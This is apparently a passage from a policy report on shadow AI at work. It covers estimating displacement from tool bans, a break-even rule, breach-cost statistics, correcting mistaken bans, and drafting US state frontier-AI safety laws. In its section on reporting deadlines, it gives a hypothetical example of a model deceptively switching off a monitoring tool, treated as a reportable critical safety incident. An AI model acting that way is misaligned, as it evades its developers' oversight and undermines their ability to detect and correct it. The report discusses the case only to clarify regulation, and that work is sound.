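The researchers could use a list experiment to reduce lying. Half of the staff would see four harmless statements, such as "I ate lunch at my desk", and say only how many were true of them. The other half would see the same four plus "I put work information into a personal AI account". If the averages were 1.9 and 2.2, the researchers would estimate that about 30% of staff had done this, without anyone having to admit it individually. The estimate would be less precise than one from a direct question. With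 1,000 people in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points.

The same questions before and after a ban, at firms with and without one, would give a displacement share. Suppose these are the results:

| How staff wrote up meetings | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Approved summariser | 60% | 0% |
| Personal AI account | 10% | 28% |
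| By hand or not at all | 30% | 72% |

Use of personal accounts rose by 18 percentage points. If it also rose by 3 points at similar firms that kept their summarisers, the ban accounts for the other 15. Since 60% of staff had lost the approved tool, the displacement share is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. A survey taken only after the ban would have found 28% of staff using personal accounts, which could have suggested a share of 28 ÷ 60, or 47%.

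Researchers could then compare this share between firms that had misread the law and firms that had banned the tool for other reasons. It might differ because staff may obey more readily when they hear that the law forbids a tool than when they hear that management dislikes it, as the health and care professionals in the Law Commission's report apparently did when they held information back. But the same staff may stop believing the legal reason once they see a client using the tool openly. Researchers could test this cheaply by describing the same ban to different employees, varying the stated reason at random and asking what their colleagues would do.

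Adding these questions to a lottery that gives some overcautious firms the correct legal answer would test the whole chain in one study, but the effect would probably be too small to detect. If the answer led an extra 5% of firms to adopt an approved tool, and unapproved use fell by 15 percentage points at those firms, average unapproved use across all the firms that received the answer would fall by 0.75 percentage points.

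Testing the last link separately is more practical. Many companies hand out AI licences in stages, and they could decide by lottery who gets one first. If people with a licence used their personal accounts much less than colleagues still on the waiting list, the lack of an approved tool would be a cause of unapproved use. If they used them just as much, correcting a firm's reading of the GDPR would be unlikely to stop them.

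## Deciding what to forbid, allow or supply

A firm usually has to decide about a tool before anyone has run such a lottery. Even rough figures for the risk of each option can help the firm see which facts would change its decision.

### The break-even rule

The rough calculation for the summariser ban works as a general rule. Let *r* be the risk from each user of an approved tool, meaning the harm to expect over a year, *R* the risk from each user of an unapproved one, and *d* the displacement share. Forbidding the approved tool then raises total risk when

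*d* > *r*/*R*.

The break-even point does not depend on how many people want the tool, so it is the same for a firm of ten and a firm of ten thousand.

Suppose 100 people at the consultancy want to use the meeting summariser, and each creates 1 unit of risk if it is approved (*r* = 1) or 4 units if they use it despite a ban (*R* = 4). Approving it creates 100 units of risk. If 30 people keep using it after a ban, they create 120 units, so the ban increases the risk. The break-even point is 25 people. If only 20 kept using it, the ban would cut the risk to 80 units.

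People who would use unapproved tools anyway do not count towards *d*. In the invented survey of meeting write-ups, the ban took the summariser away from 60 of every 100 staff and raised the number using personal accounts from 13 to 28. The risk would be 60 + 13 × 4 = 112 units without the ban, and it is also 28 × 4 = 112 units with it. A manager who forgot about the 13 would compare 112 with 60 and think that the ban had nearly doubled the risk.

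### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores the benefits of using the tool. If each user gains *b* from either tool, in the same units as the harm, the break-even share falls to (*r* − *b*)/(*R* − *b*). With *b* = 0.5, it is 14% instead of 25%. If *b* is greater than *r*, the ban does more harm than good even if everyone obeys it. But the firm should not simply subtract the benefit from the harm, because it gets most of the benefit while its clients and the people in the meetings bear much of the harm.

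The rule also gives every user equal weight, although a few people account for much of the AI use. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a security firm that Akamai recently bought. In that data, the average user had 36 AI conversations, while each of the top 5% had at least 144. The top 5% therefore accounted for at least a fifth of all conversations. They are also probably the most likely to defy a ban, because they have the most to lose. If only they carried on, the displacement share would be 5% when measured by people but at least 20% when measured by conversations, and 20% is close to break-even in the consultancy's case. Where possible, a firm should base the displacement share on the amount of use rather than the number of users.

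Looking only at averages can also miss rare but severe harm. Suppose that *R* = 4 represents a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 4,000, and *r* = 1 the same chance of losing 1,000. If these chances are independent, 30 people with personal accounts give the firm about a 3% chance of losing 4,000, and 100 people with the approved tool give it about a 10% chance of losing 1,000. A small consultancy that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one should worry about displacement more than the break-even rule suggests. However, the approved provider would hold everyone's transcripts, so a single breach there could expose all of them. Personal accounts may be spread over several providers.

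This arithmetic does not apply to a use that the law forbids. The consultancy may not score its employees' emotions from their voices, even if some of them would otherwise do it with another tool. It can still reduce displacement by supplying a lawful tool that does most of the same job, such as a summariser without the scoring.

### Whether unapproved tools are riskier

The break-even point depends on how much riskier unapproved tools are, which probably differs by type of harm and which nobody appears to have measured properly. A personal account and a business account may run the same model, in which case the minutes will contain the same mistakes and only the checking will differ. An employee who hides their use of AI can't ask a colleague to look for AI errors, but fear of discovery might make them check more carefully. People may also trust a tool too much because their employer chose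 it. For errors, then, *R* may be close to *r*, and almost any ban that reduces use would reduce the harm.

Confidentiality is more likely to depend on which account staff use. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and blocking what staff send over the internet, found in its 2026 threat report that the average organisation detected 223 incidents a month in which staff sent data to generative AI against company policy. Source code made up 42% of these, regulated data such as health and financial records 32%, and intellectual property 16%. Half of the organisations had no enforceable data policy for these applications, so they may have missed many incidents. The figures show that sensitive material reaches AI providers, but they combine approved and unapproved tools, so they don't show whether more of it goes through personal accounts.

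Contracts and records differ more clearly. Akamai reports that 47% of workplace AI conversations took place under personal identities. A firm may be unable to check where the provider stores data from these accounts, make it delete the data on schedule, or show an auditor what happened. A work email address doesn't solve the problem, because some people use one to open a free personal account. Akamai says such accounts make up 14.4% of all workplace conversations, but its chart shows 14.4% of conversations under corporate identities, which is about 8% of the total. It also states that the data in these accounts went into training public models, which is too sweeping because providers' terms differ and some let users opt out.

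These controls matter most after something has gone wrong. According to Akamai, news outlets reported in early 2026 that a US official had put internal documents from the country's cybersecurity agency into a public AI tool. The documents weren't classified, and no attacker was involved. If the same thing happened at the consultancy with a business account, the firm could look up who had uploaded what and hold the provider to its deletion terms. With a personal account, the firm would have to rely on the employee to remember and admit what they had uploaded.

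Unapproved tools are therefore probably riskier for confidential material, but the four-to-one ratio is invented. The true ratio could be close to one for a paid personal plan from the same provider and far higher for an obscure free website.

### Where the $670,000 comes from

A widely repeated figure puts the extra cost of shadow AI at $670,000 per data breach. It comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The Ponemon Institute, a research company, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025, and IBM paid for the study and analysed the results. The report contains several comparisons that are easy to confuse:

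| Comparison | Average costs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations with a lot of shadow AI, against those with little or none | $4.74 million and $4.07 million | $670,000 |
| Breaches involving shadow AI, against all breaches | $4.63 million and $4.44 million | $190,000 |
| Breaches involving shadow AI, against those involving the organisation's own AI | $4.63 million and $4.46 million | $170,000 |

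The $670,000 is a difference between two groups of organisations, whose breaches need not have involved AI. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes it as the difference between breaches caused by shadow AI and by sanctioned AI, but it is nearly four times what IBM's data give for that comparison. VentureBeat (2025) correctly reports the $4.63 million but calls it nearly 16% more than the $4.44 million average, when it is about 4% more. The 16% fits the comparison between the two groups of organisations, so the article probably mixed up the two comparisons. IBM's own summary makes this mistake easy, because it introduces the $670,000 immediately after the share of organisations that had a breach involving shadow AI.

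Even the correct comparison doesn't show that shadow AI caused the extra cost. Breaches averaged $10.22 million at American organisations, which made up 11% of the sample, and must have averaged about $3.7 million at the others. If 16% of the organisations with a lot of shadow AI were American, against 6% of the rest, that difference alone would produce a gap of about $650,000. IBM doesn't report the actual split.

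Another of IBM's results points to a similar problem. In its list of factors that raise the cost of a breach, shadow AI adds about $200,000 and "adoption of AI tools" in general adds about $194,000. Perhaps organisations that use a lot of AI of any kind have more valuable data or more complicated systems. IBM acknowledges that it can't calculate margins of error from its sample or tell how far factors it left out explain the results.

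The break-even rule depends on the expected harm per user, which in turn depends on the likelihood and cost of a breach. Every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so the study can't show whether shadow AI makes one more likely. More of them reported an incident involving shadow AI (20%) than one involving their own AI (13%), but that could be because more people were using unapproved tools. The ratio of $4.46 million to $4.63 million compares only the costs of breaches that happened. Using it as the break-even share (96%) would make nearly every ban look safe without accounting for how likely a breach is.

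According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose to 43%, and their average cost rose to $5.39 million. The average cost of all breaches also rose by 12%, to $4.99 million, which accounts for about three-quarters of the increase for shadow AI breaches. Shadow AI breaches now cost 8% more than the average breach, up from 4%, though each year's study covers different organisations.

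### Correcting a mistaken ban

The consultancy can check whether its ban is based on a mistake and, if so, lift it. It should first count how many people use personal accounts now, so that it can compare later figures with that number.

The organisation can then record each time it refuses a request to use an AI tool. The record should give the product and type of account, the data, the purpose, the date, who decided, and the legal provision they relied on. Answers to the questions for tracing a refusal to its source can supply most of this. If ten refusals were put down to "GDPR" without naming an article, one good answer about what the GDPR requires may settle all ten.

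Next, the firm needs that answer in writing from a qualified person. The question should be specific, such as "May we use this product, with work accounts, to summarise routine internal meetings in Madrid, and on what conditions?" rather than "Is AI note-taking legal?" The answer should separate what the law forbids, what it allows on conditions, what is unclear, and what it leaves to the firm. If the answer is no, it should name the provision so that someone else can check it. The answer also needs a review date, since the AI Act's deadlines have already moved once.

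The lawyer should know how many people already use personal accounts, because the alternative to the summariser for some staff is a chatbot the organisation has no contract for. Without that number, the lawyer will probably compare the summariser with using no AI.

The firm then has to turn the answer into a rule that staff can use. For the summariser it might read:

> Staff may use the company summariser, signed in with their work account, for routine internal meetings such as a weekly planning call, but not for disciplinary hearings. They are legally required to tell everyone before the summariser starts. For client meetings, our own policy also requires them to get the client's written agreement first.

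The rule should include examples, because people classifying AI systems have found them more useful than links to the legal text. It should also specify the account as well as the product, because an employee who reads "Copilot is approved" could easily open the wrong version. In Akamai's data, more than 60% of conversations with the ordinary version of Microsoft's Copilot took place under personal identities, compared with about 9% for the version in Microsoft's business software.

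### Whether staff learn from written rules

A short, clear rule may still teach staff very little. Köbis, Oded and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Less More?* by randomly assigning 1,235 employees of an international technology company to read a 19-page anti-bribery policy in legal language, a two-page version, a single illustrated page, or nothing. They then answered questions about the rules and about what they thought was normal in the company, and played a bribery game with real rewards.

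None of the three versions improved employees' knowledge or reduced bribery compared with reading nothing. The short versions did no better than the long one. Employees' beliefs about the rules and their behaviour in the game followed what they thought was normal.

Radical Compliance's *Study*, a blog post for compliance officers, adds that the company was about to introduce its first anti-corruption policy and that employees could read for as long as they liked. One question was which of four situations was not a warning sign. Many people could probably answer that from common sense, so the group without a policy may have had little left to learn. AI rules include more things that nobody could guess, such as which account to use, so a page that states them might teach more.

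The result about norms is less encouraging. If an employee sees the whole team pasting transcripts into personal chatbots, they may conclude that this is allowed, even if the policy forbids it. However, Köbis and colleagues assigned the policies at random but not the norms, so people may be willing to pay bribes first and then tell themselves that everyone does it.

The experiment took place at one company and tested a document that people read once, not a manager's explanation or a rule that staff look up when they need it. The consultancy could run a small test by sending the summariser rule to half of its teams, chosen at random, and asking everyone about four or five cases three weeks later. If the two halves scored the same, the consultancy would know that sending the rule had not been enough.

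It could also rely less on staff reading the rule. Radical Compliance's *More Thoughts on Policies* recommends building rules into procedures, for example with a payment system that blocks payments to a supplier until someone has completed the background checks. Similarly, the summariser could accept only work accounts, notify everyone in the meeting that it is running, and stay off in meetings that HR has marked as disciplinary. Staff would then follow much of the rule without having read it.

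### Supplying a tool and measuring again

Permission to use AI is not much use without a tool that does the job. In a Cybernews survey of over 1,000 American employees, reported by Journal of Accountancy, 52% said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said these fully met their needs. Before buying a tool, the consultancy should ask people with personal accounts what they use them for. It should also check that the contract covers what personal accounts lack, especially storage, deletion, training on the firm's data, and logs.

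An approved tool also attracts people who did not use AI before. With *r* = 1 and *R* = 4, each person who switches from a personal account removes three units of risk and each new user adds one. Total risk falls only if the tool attracts fewer than three new users for every person who switches. Otherwise, the firm may still want the new users for their work, but it should not describe the result as a reduction in risk.

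The best recent figures on what happens as approved accounts spread come from Netskope, which tracked AI use at its customers over a year, mostly in 2025:

| | Start of the year | End of the year |
|---|---|---|
| AI users with a personal account | 78% | 47% |
| AI users with an account managed by their employer | 25% | 62% |
| AI users with both | 4% | 9% |

The share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, but their number may have risen, because the average organisation had three times as many AI users by the end of the year. If that growth applies to the whole group, every 100 AI users became 300, and the number with personal accounts rose from 78 to 141. Had the share stayed at 78%, the number would have reached 234, so the managed accounts may have prevented a much larger rise. Netskope can't show whether they did, because it didn't compare organisations that supplied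 accounts with similar ones that didn't.

Netskope sees the growing group of people with both managed and personal accounts as a sign that approved tools still lack features or convenience. Yet among people with a managed account, the share who also had a personal one hardly changed, from 16% to about 15%. Most people with a managed account apparently didn't use a personal one as well, though Netskope's figures may miss much of what people do on their own phones.

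Hale reported in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (October 2026) that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. That share might have been higher if companies hadn't supplied tools, so it doesn't show that supplying them fails.

Netskope also argues that blocking works. Its evidence is that the number of AI applications it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the average organisation went from using six to using eight. But few organisations would have used hundreds of new applications even without a block. In Akamai's data, only about one person in twenty uses an organisation's tenth most popular application. Blocking a risky application probably causes little displacement if the firm supplies a good alternative, but we can't confirm this from a count of applications.

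The consultancy should therefore repeat its first count more than once, each time reporting the number of people on personal accounts as well as the percentage. According to *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure that draws on industry research, unapproved applications often stay in use for long periods. A drop in the week after the new tool arrives may only mean people are trying it out.

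### How a correction can go wrong

People can drop the conditions from a permission as they pass it on, just as they can turn a warning into a ban. For example, the lawyers might approve summaries of routine internal meetings, a team leader might tell staff that "legal has cleared AI note-taking", and someone might then record a disciplinary hearing. A permission can also become too broad when the tool changes. If an update adds a feature that infers speakers' moods from their voices, the existing permission could cover a prohibited use. The firm can reduce these risks by putting an example of a forbidden use beside each permitted one, as the sample rule does, and by making someone responsible for checking updates. Its follow-up survey should count answers that are looser than the actual rule as well as those that are stricter.

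A firm may also publish rules mainly to protect itself. Some readers of Radical Compliance admitted this, and one called policies a "comfort blanket" that lets a company say it told everyone. A firm that tracks only how many employees have clicked "I have read this" can't tell whether anyone understood the rules.

Finding out about existing use creates a different problem. The consultancy might offer an amnesty to staff who report the unapproved tools they use. If an employee then admits to pasting a transcript with a colleague's medical details into one, this may count as a personal data breach. Under the GDPR, a firm generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless harm to people is unlikely. The consultancy may also have to tell a client, who did not agree to the amnesty. The employee's name would then be in an incident file, and a new manager may not honour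 the amnesty.

Staff whose managers have tolerated their use of unapproved AI may be especially exposed. In the Cybernews survey, three-quarters of people using unapproved AI admitted sharing possibly sensitive information with it, and 57% of them said their direct managers knew about the tools and supported their use. These staff may think they have permission, but if the firm later disciplines someone, the manager may not remember giving permission.

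An anonymous count avoids most of this and is enough for the break-even calculation. If the firm needs names, for example to get a client's data deleted, someone with authority over discipline should first put the promise in writing. The promise should state which conduct and dates it covers, who will see the reports, and what the firm may have to disclose to regulators or clients. Employees can then decide what to report before they incriminate themselves.

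## Drafting AI safety rules that are read correctly

A firm can correct its own misreading of a law, but other firms may still misread the same wording. Drafters can prevent some of these mistakes for everyone, though doing so usually involves trade-offs. Three American state laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are a good test case because they place duties on a few developers whose products are used by millions of people.

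Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. Illinois came third with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The three texts are available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025; unofficial copy), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three use the same definitions to decide who is covered. A frontier developer is someone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its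 affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion of damage.

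| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovering it | 72 hours from establishing it, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief in it | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
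| Time to report if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

An accountancy firm that uses a chatbot has not trained a model, so it has no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue.

### Whether ordinary users think they are covered

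We would need a survey about these particular laws to find out how many users know this. The readiness polls by Conga, Deloitte and Bitkom were about the EU's AI Act, so they don't answer the question. There is an indirect hint in the 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, where reading about AI rules lowered planned adoption mainly in small firms, most of which the rules would not have covered. But many American firms may never have heard of the RAISE Act, and those firms can't wrongly think it covers them.

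Some of the legal commentary could encourage the mistake. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* offers advice to "businesses" on what they need to know and how to prepare, although the law covers only developers. The article also describes the law as covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, omitting the smaller ones that must also publish basic facts and report incidents. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the RAISE Act does not regulate ordinary users "as a separate class", which might suggest to users that it regulates them in some other way. It also gives the law's starting date as 1 July 2027, six months after the correct date.

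A&O Shearman's alert *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* incorrectly states that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents on their websites. The statute requires them to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempts the reports from public records requests. A developer that relied on the alert could publish information it was free to keep confidential and still miss the legal deadline for reporting to the office.

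Statutes can also mislead users. In New York, only large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. But the penalty clause refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without one, a term the Act doesn't define. Illinois has almost the same clause. The clause presumably doesn't cover people who never had to file, because it refers to a disclosure "as required by this section". Still, the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so an accountancy firm that puts a chatbot on its website may well be deploying one. A reader who knows the EU's AI Act, where a deployer is anyone who uses AI in their work, could think that even internal use counts. The penalty of $1,000 a day is enough to make a cautious lawyer hesitate.

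### Precise rules or broad standards

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the classic economic analysis of the subject, distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 50, lawmakers do it before anyone drives. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", drivers have to predict what a court will decide afterwards. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so the extra work is worthwhile when many people face the same question.

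Suppose a precise rule costs €5 million more to write than a standard and saves each firm €2,000 in legal advice. It pays for itself once 2,500 firms have used it. A rule on meeting summarisers would easily reach that many firms. A rule for ten frontier developers would have to save each of them €500,000 to break even, and it might be out of date within a year. This suggests writing precise rules for everyday office uses and broader standards for new kinds of catastrophic risk. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) similarly recommends starting frontier regulation with high-level principles under close supervision, then making the requirements more specific as regulators learn.

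Precision helps readers who don't know what a vague word demands, but it also makes a rule easier to game. Raskolnikov describes an American tax penalty for companies that move their legal home abroad, which spared those with "substantial business activities" in the new country. The tax authorities first interpreted this phrase through a list of factors with a safe harbour and examples, then through a list of factors alone. After ten years, they settled on a clear rule that 25% of the group's employees, pay, assets and income had to be in the new country. Companies can now tell whether they pass, but a company at 24% can also tell exactly how much it has to move to avoid the penalty.

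A standard can loosen even if nobody rewrites it. Raskolnikov argues that clients press their lawyers to accept less and less effort as sufficient, so the lawyers' shared reading of a vague law becomes more lenient until the government steps in. This seems to contradict Langevoort and Rasmussen, who expect lawyers to exaggerate risk, but each account could be right about different clients. A company that stands to save a lot of tax will pay for a bold legal opinion, whereas a firm asking about a meeting summariser gains little from one. If so, a vague AI law could lead large developers to underestimate what it requires and the firms that use their models to overestimate it.

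The state laws combine the two approaches. A large developer must write a framework describing how it handles ten matters, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting its model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The developer decides most of the content, but the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. The company that knows the model best therefore writes the precise rules, and should have little trouble understanding them. The risk is that a developer covers all ten matters but promises little, so that it is hard to fine. New York requires the description to be "in detail" and California does not, so empty promises may be harder to defend in New York.

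Even when a rule sets a reporting deadline, it can be unclear when the time starts to run. One kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose an engineer notices on Monday that a model has switched off a monitoring tool, and the safety team concludes on Friday that it did so deceptively. In New York, a developer that counts 72 hours from the team's conclusion has until the following Monday. A regulator who thinks the engineer already had grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred would say the deadline passed on Thursday. A worked example in official guidance could settle which date applies without changing the law.

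Defined terms can also mislead readers. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The theft of model weights counts under the reporting duty only if it results in death or bodily injury, while property damage is enough under the whistleblower protections. An employee who looks up the wrong definition will misunderstand the reporting duty, even after reading the statute carefully.

### Numerical thresholds

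A threshold such as 10²⁶ operations tells a developer fairly early whether the law will apply. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), AI laws use such thresholds mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. They help developers who are unsure whether the law covers them more than they help users, who may know only that their chatbot is one of the big ones.

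The drawback of a fixed compute threshold is that it becomes outdated. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, a pace that means tenfold growth in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations and 165 would exceed 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A developer that was right to think the law didn't apply to it could therefore come under it a few years later, even if the wording stayed the same.

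A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the laws count the computing power used to train a model but not to run it. A capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each answer. A developer could choose the second design for good technical reasons or to avoid the law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* states that no existing threshold regime has an independent technical check on the training compute that developers report.

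Drafters can narrow one numerical threshold by adding a second, such as a revenue test. The revenue test spares small developers, and anyone with access to the accounts can check it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue test. Developers now have one coverage test to learn instead of two. But a poorly funded laboratory with a dangerous model is exempt from the heavier duties, and California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies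 may need further legislation.

California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can find out earlier if the law covers them, whether the test can be simpler, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Few laws make anyone responsible for making them easier to read. But the department can only recommend changes, so the legislature may still take years to act.

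### Saying who is outside

A list of exclusions directly addresses overestimates of a law's scope, but it can also imply that the law covers everything not listed. The state laws contain several exclusions, most of which concern events rather than people. For example, a "catastrophic risk" does not include a risk from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form. New York does exempt accredited universities in the state for academic research on AI, but a reader could wrongly infer that if universities need an exemption, businesses that use AI might be covered.

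Suppose a draft contains this invented clause:

> Any person who deploys or operates an advanced AI model in this State must file a safety statement with the Office each year.

The drafters meant it for large developers. A clearer version might read:

> (1) A large developer must file a safety statement with the Office each year for every advanced AI model it offers in this State.
>
> (2) A person who only uses an advanced AI model, or builds a product on one, does not have to file, whatever the person's revenue. This exclusion does not apply if the person or an affiliate trained the model.
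>
> (3) A person who modifies someone else's model has trained it only if the computing power used for the modification alone exceeds the limit in section 2.
>
> (4) Example: An accountancy firm with revenue of $2 billion pays for a chatbot and puts it on its website. The firm does not have to file. The company that trained the chatbot's model must file if it is a large developer.
>
> (5) Other laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination, still apply to people who use AI.

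The reference to affiliates stops a developer from avoiding the law by training a model in one company and "only using" it in another. The last paragraph guards against the opposite misreading, that an exclusion from this law is a general permission.

The third paragraph settles a question that the state laws leave slightly open. Suppose a hospital group with large revenues takes an open model that someone else trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and adapts it to medical records with another 10²¹. The laws count both the original training and any later adaptation towards the threshold. California and New York also require that the developer itself used enough computing power to reach it. The hospital group used only 1/200,000 as much as the original training, so it is probably not covered. Illinois words this condition more briefly, and a cautious lawyer could doubt that the group is exempt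 there.

A drawback of the redrafted clause is that it clearly excludes someone who uses very little computing power to strip the safeguards from an open model. A legislature might decide that it wants to cover such people, a decision the drafters had been able to avoid with the vague wording.

### Examples and safe harbours

Worked examples address a different mistake, in which someone understands the definition but applies it wrongly. Schnitzer and colleagues found that practitioners do consult them, but examples go out of date quickly, and readers may copy the answer for a system that only looks similar. Presenting examples in pairs helps prevent such copying. The accountancy firm's chatbot could be shown next to a firm that trains its own large model, with a sentence on which fact makes the difference. Readers also have to find the right example, and the Commission's draft guidelines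 on high-risk systems contain over 130 pages of them.

A safe harbour suits firms that understand a rule but can't tell how much they must do to comply. All three state laws contain a modest one: a developer meets its duty to publish the required facts about a new model by putting them in its system card, the document that usually accompanies a release. Developers then don't have to worry about the format, and the public loses no information.

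Another safe harbour would let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's. In California and New York, it covers incident reporting if the state has designated a federal rule that is roughly as strict or stricter. In Illinois, it covers the whole Act, but only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law.

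The main danger of a safe harbour is that firms do what it lists and stop looking for other dangers. A checklist of tests for today's models could protect a developer whose next model is dangerous in a way that no test covers. Drafters can give a safe harbour an expiry date, or deny it to anyone who knows of a danger it doesn't address. Either condition brings back some of the uncertainty the safe harbour removed.

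### Penalties that start low

A penalty that starts near zero and rises with the severity of the breach can ease a firm's fear of being penalised, but it doesn't correct a misreading of the rule. As in Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm has less reason to do more than the rule requires if a slight breach costs it almost nothing. The state laws partly follow this approach by tying fines to the severity of the violation. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that files its disclosure statement 30 days late could owe $30,000, plus any unpaid charges.

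Low fines can also make compliance optional. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been: a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.1% of the damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. Other laws may add liability, but these fines alone would hardly make a developer take full account of the harm a disaster would do. A drafter could keep the starting fines this low and allow much higher ones for serious or deliberate breaches. Regulators would then need to publish typical fines as well as the maximum, because frightened readers tend to remember the maximum.

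### Asking the regulator

Some questions are too specific for a statute to answer. The US Internal Revenue Service handles such questions about tax through private letter rulings, which are written answers to individual taxpayers. It is generally bound by a ruling towards the taxpayer who asked, provided the facts they gave were complete and correct. A similar service for AI would help firms whose lawyers disagree, and managers worried about being blamed for a decision could point to the regulator's answer. But the answer may arrive after the product has changed, and the regulator may find it hard to reverse a mistaken ruling. Publishing the answers without names would let other firms learn from them.

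Sandboxes, in which firms develop or test a system under a regulator's supervision, are for questions that neither the firm nor the regulator can yet answer. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines, though not from claims by people it harms. Sandboxes have few places and take months and a lot of staff time, so they don't suit a small firm that only needs a short answer on whether it may use AI to summarise meetings.

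Publicly correcting myths is much cheaper, but it works only on false beliefs, and only if the correction reaches the people who hold them. A regulator that collects complaints about strictness, as the Myth Busters panel did, will also miss people who think the rules are laxer than they are. A good page on the RAISE Act would correct both the belief that every business using AI must file and the belief that small developers have no duties. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must still publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents.

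By November 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together data protection authorities, had adopted 35 guidelines on the GDPR. Users found them helpful but often too long and too theoretical, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), which drew on contributions from businesses, civil society groups, governments and data protection authorities. The Commission asked for concise answers to concrete problems, in language that is clear to people without legal training, such as those in small firms and voluntary organisations.

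In 2020 the Commission called for guidelines on scientific research, but four years later the Board still hadn't adopted them. National authorities in three countries each took a different view of the proper legal basis for handling personal data in clinical trials. A researcher who followed one authority's advice could look mistaken to another, so reading the rules more carefully would not have solved the problem.

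When firms asked authorities directly for help, some authorities engaged actively, while others answered slowly, vaguely or not at all. Only five authorities said they had enough staff, and all the authorities together received over 100,000 complaints a year. These reports come from interested parties and don't test what firms understood, but they suggest that authorities should staff a help service before building a website for it.

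In October 2025 the Commission opened the AI Act Service Desk, which takes questions about the Act through an online form. It could help small firms that can't afford a lawyer, but its answers don't bind the courts. Counting the questions answered would not show whether the desk corrects misreadings, but the Commission could test users' knowledge before and after a reply, with people still waiting for an answer as a comparison group.

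### When overcaution may be worth having

All of this assumes that an accurate reading is better than a cautious one. For some risks that is doubtful. Suppose a developer can't tell whether a model is dangerous. Holding back a safe model costs *C*, releasing a dangerous one costs *H*, and *p* is the chance that it is dangerous. Holding it back is better if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

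*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, a chance of harm just over 0.1% is enough to justify waiting. A developer that waits for more tests because it overestimates the law's strictness may then benefit everyone. The case for waiting is stronger still if the harm is irreversible, because the developer can release the model later but can't recall its weights once they are out.

The argument supports caution only in certain decisions by certain companies. It does not apply to an accountancy firm that gives up a chatbot because it thinks the RAISE Act covers the firm, since giving up the chatbot does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Caution can also do harm, because a developer that reports every odd output as a critical safety incident could make a serious report easy to miss. And if customers switch to a less careful developer because of a delay, the delay protects fewer people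 than it seems to.

Drafters who want a safety margin can write it into the rule by lowering the threshold, requiring an extra test or imposing a waiting period, and stating the requirement clearly. A margin that depends on organisations thinking the rule is stricter than it is disappears as soon as somebody reads the law properly, and it mostly restricts timid organisations.

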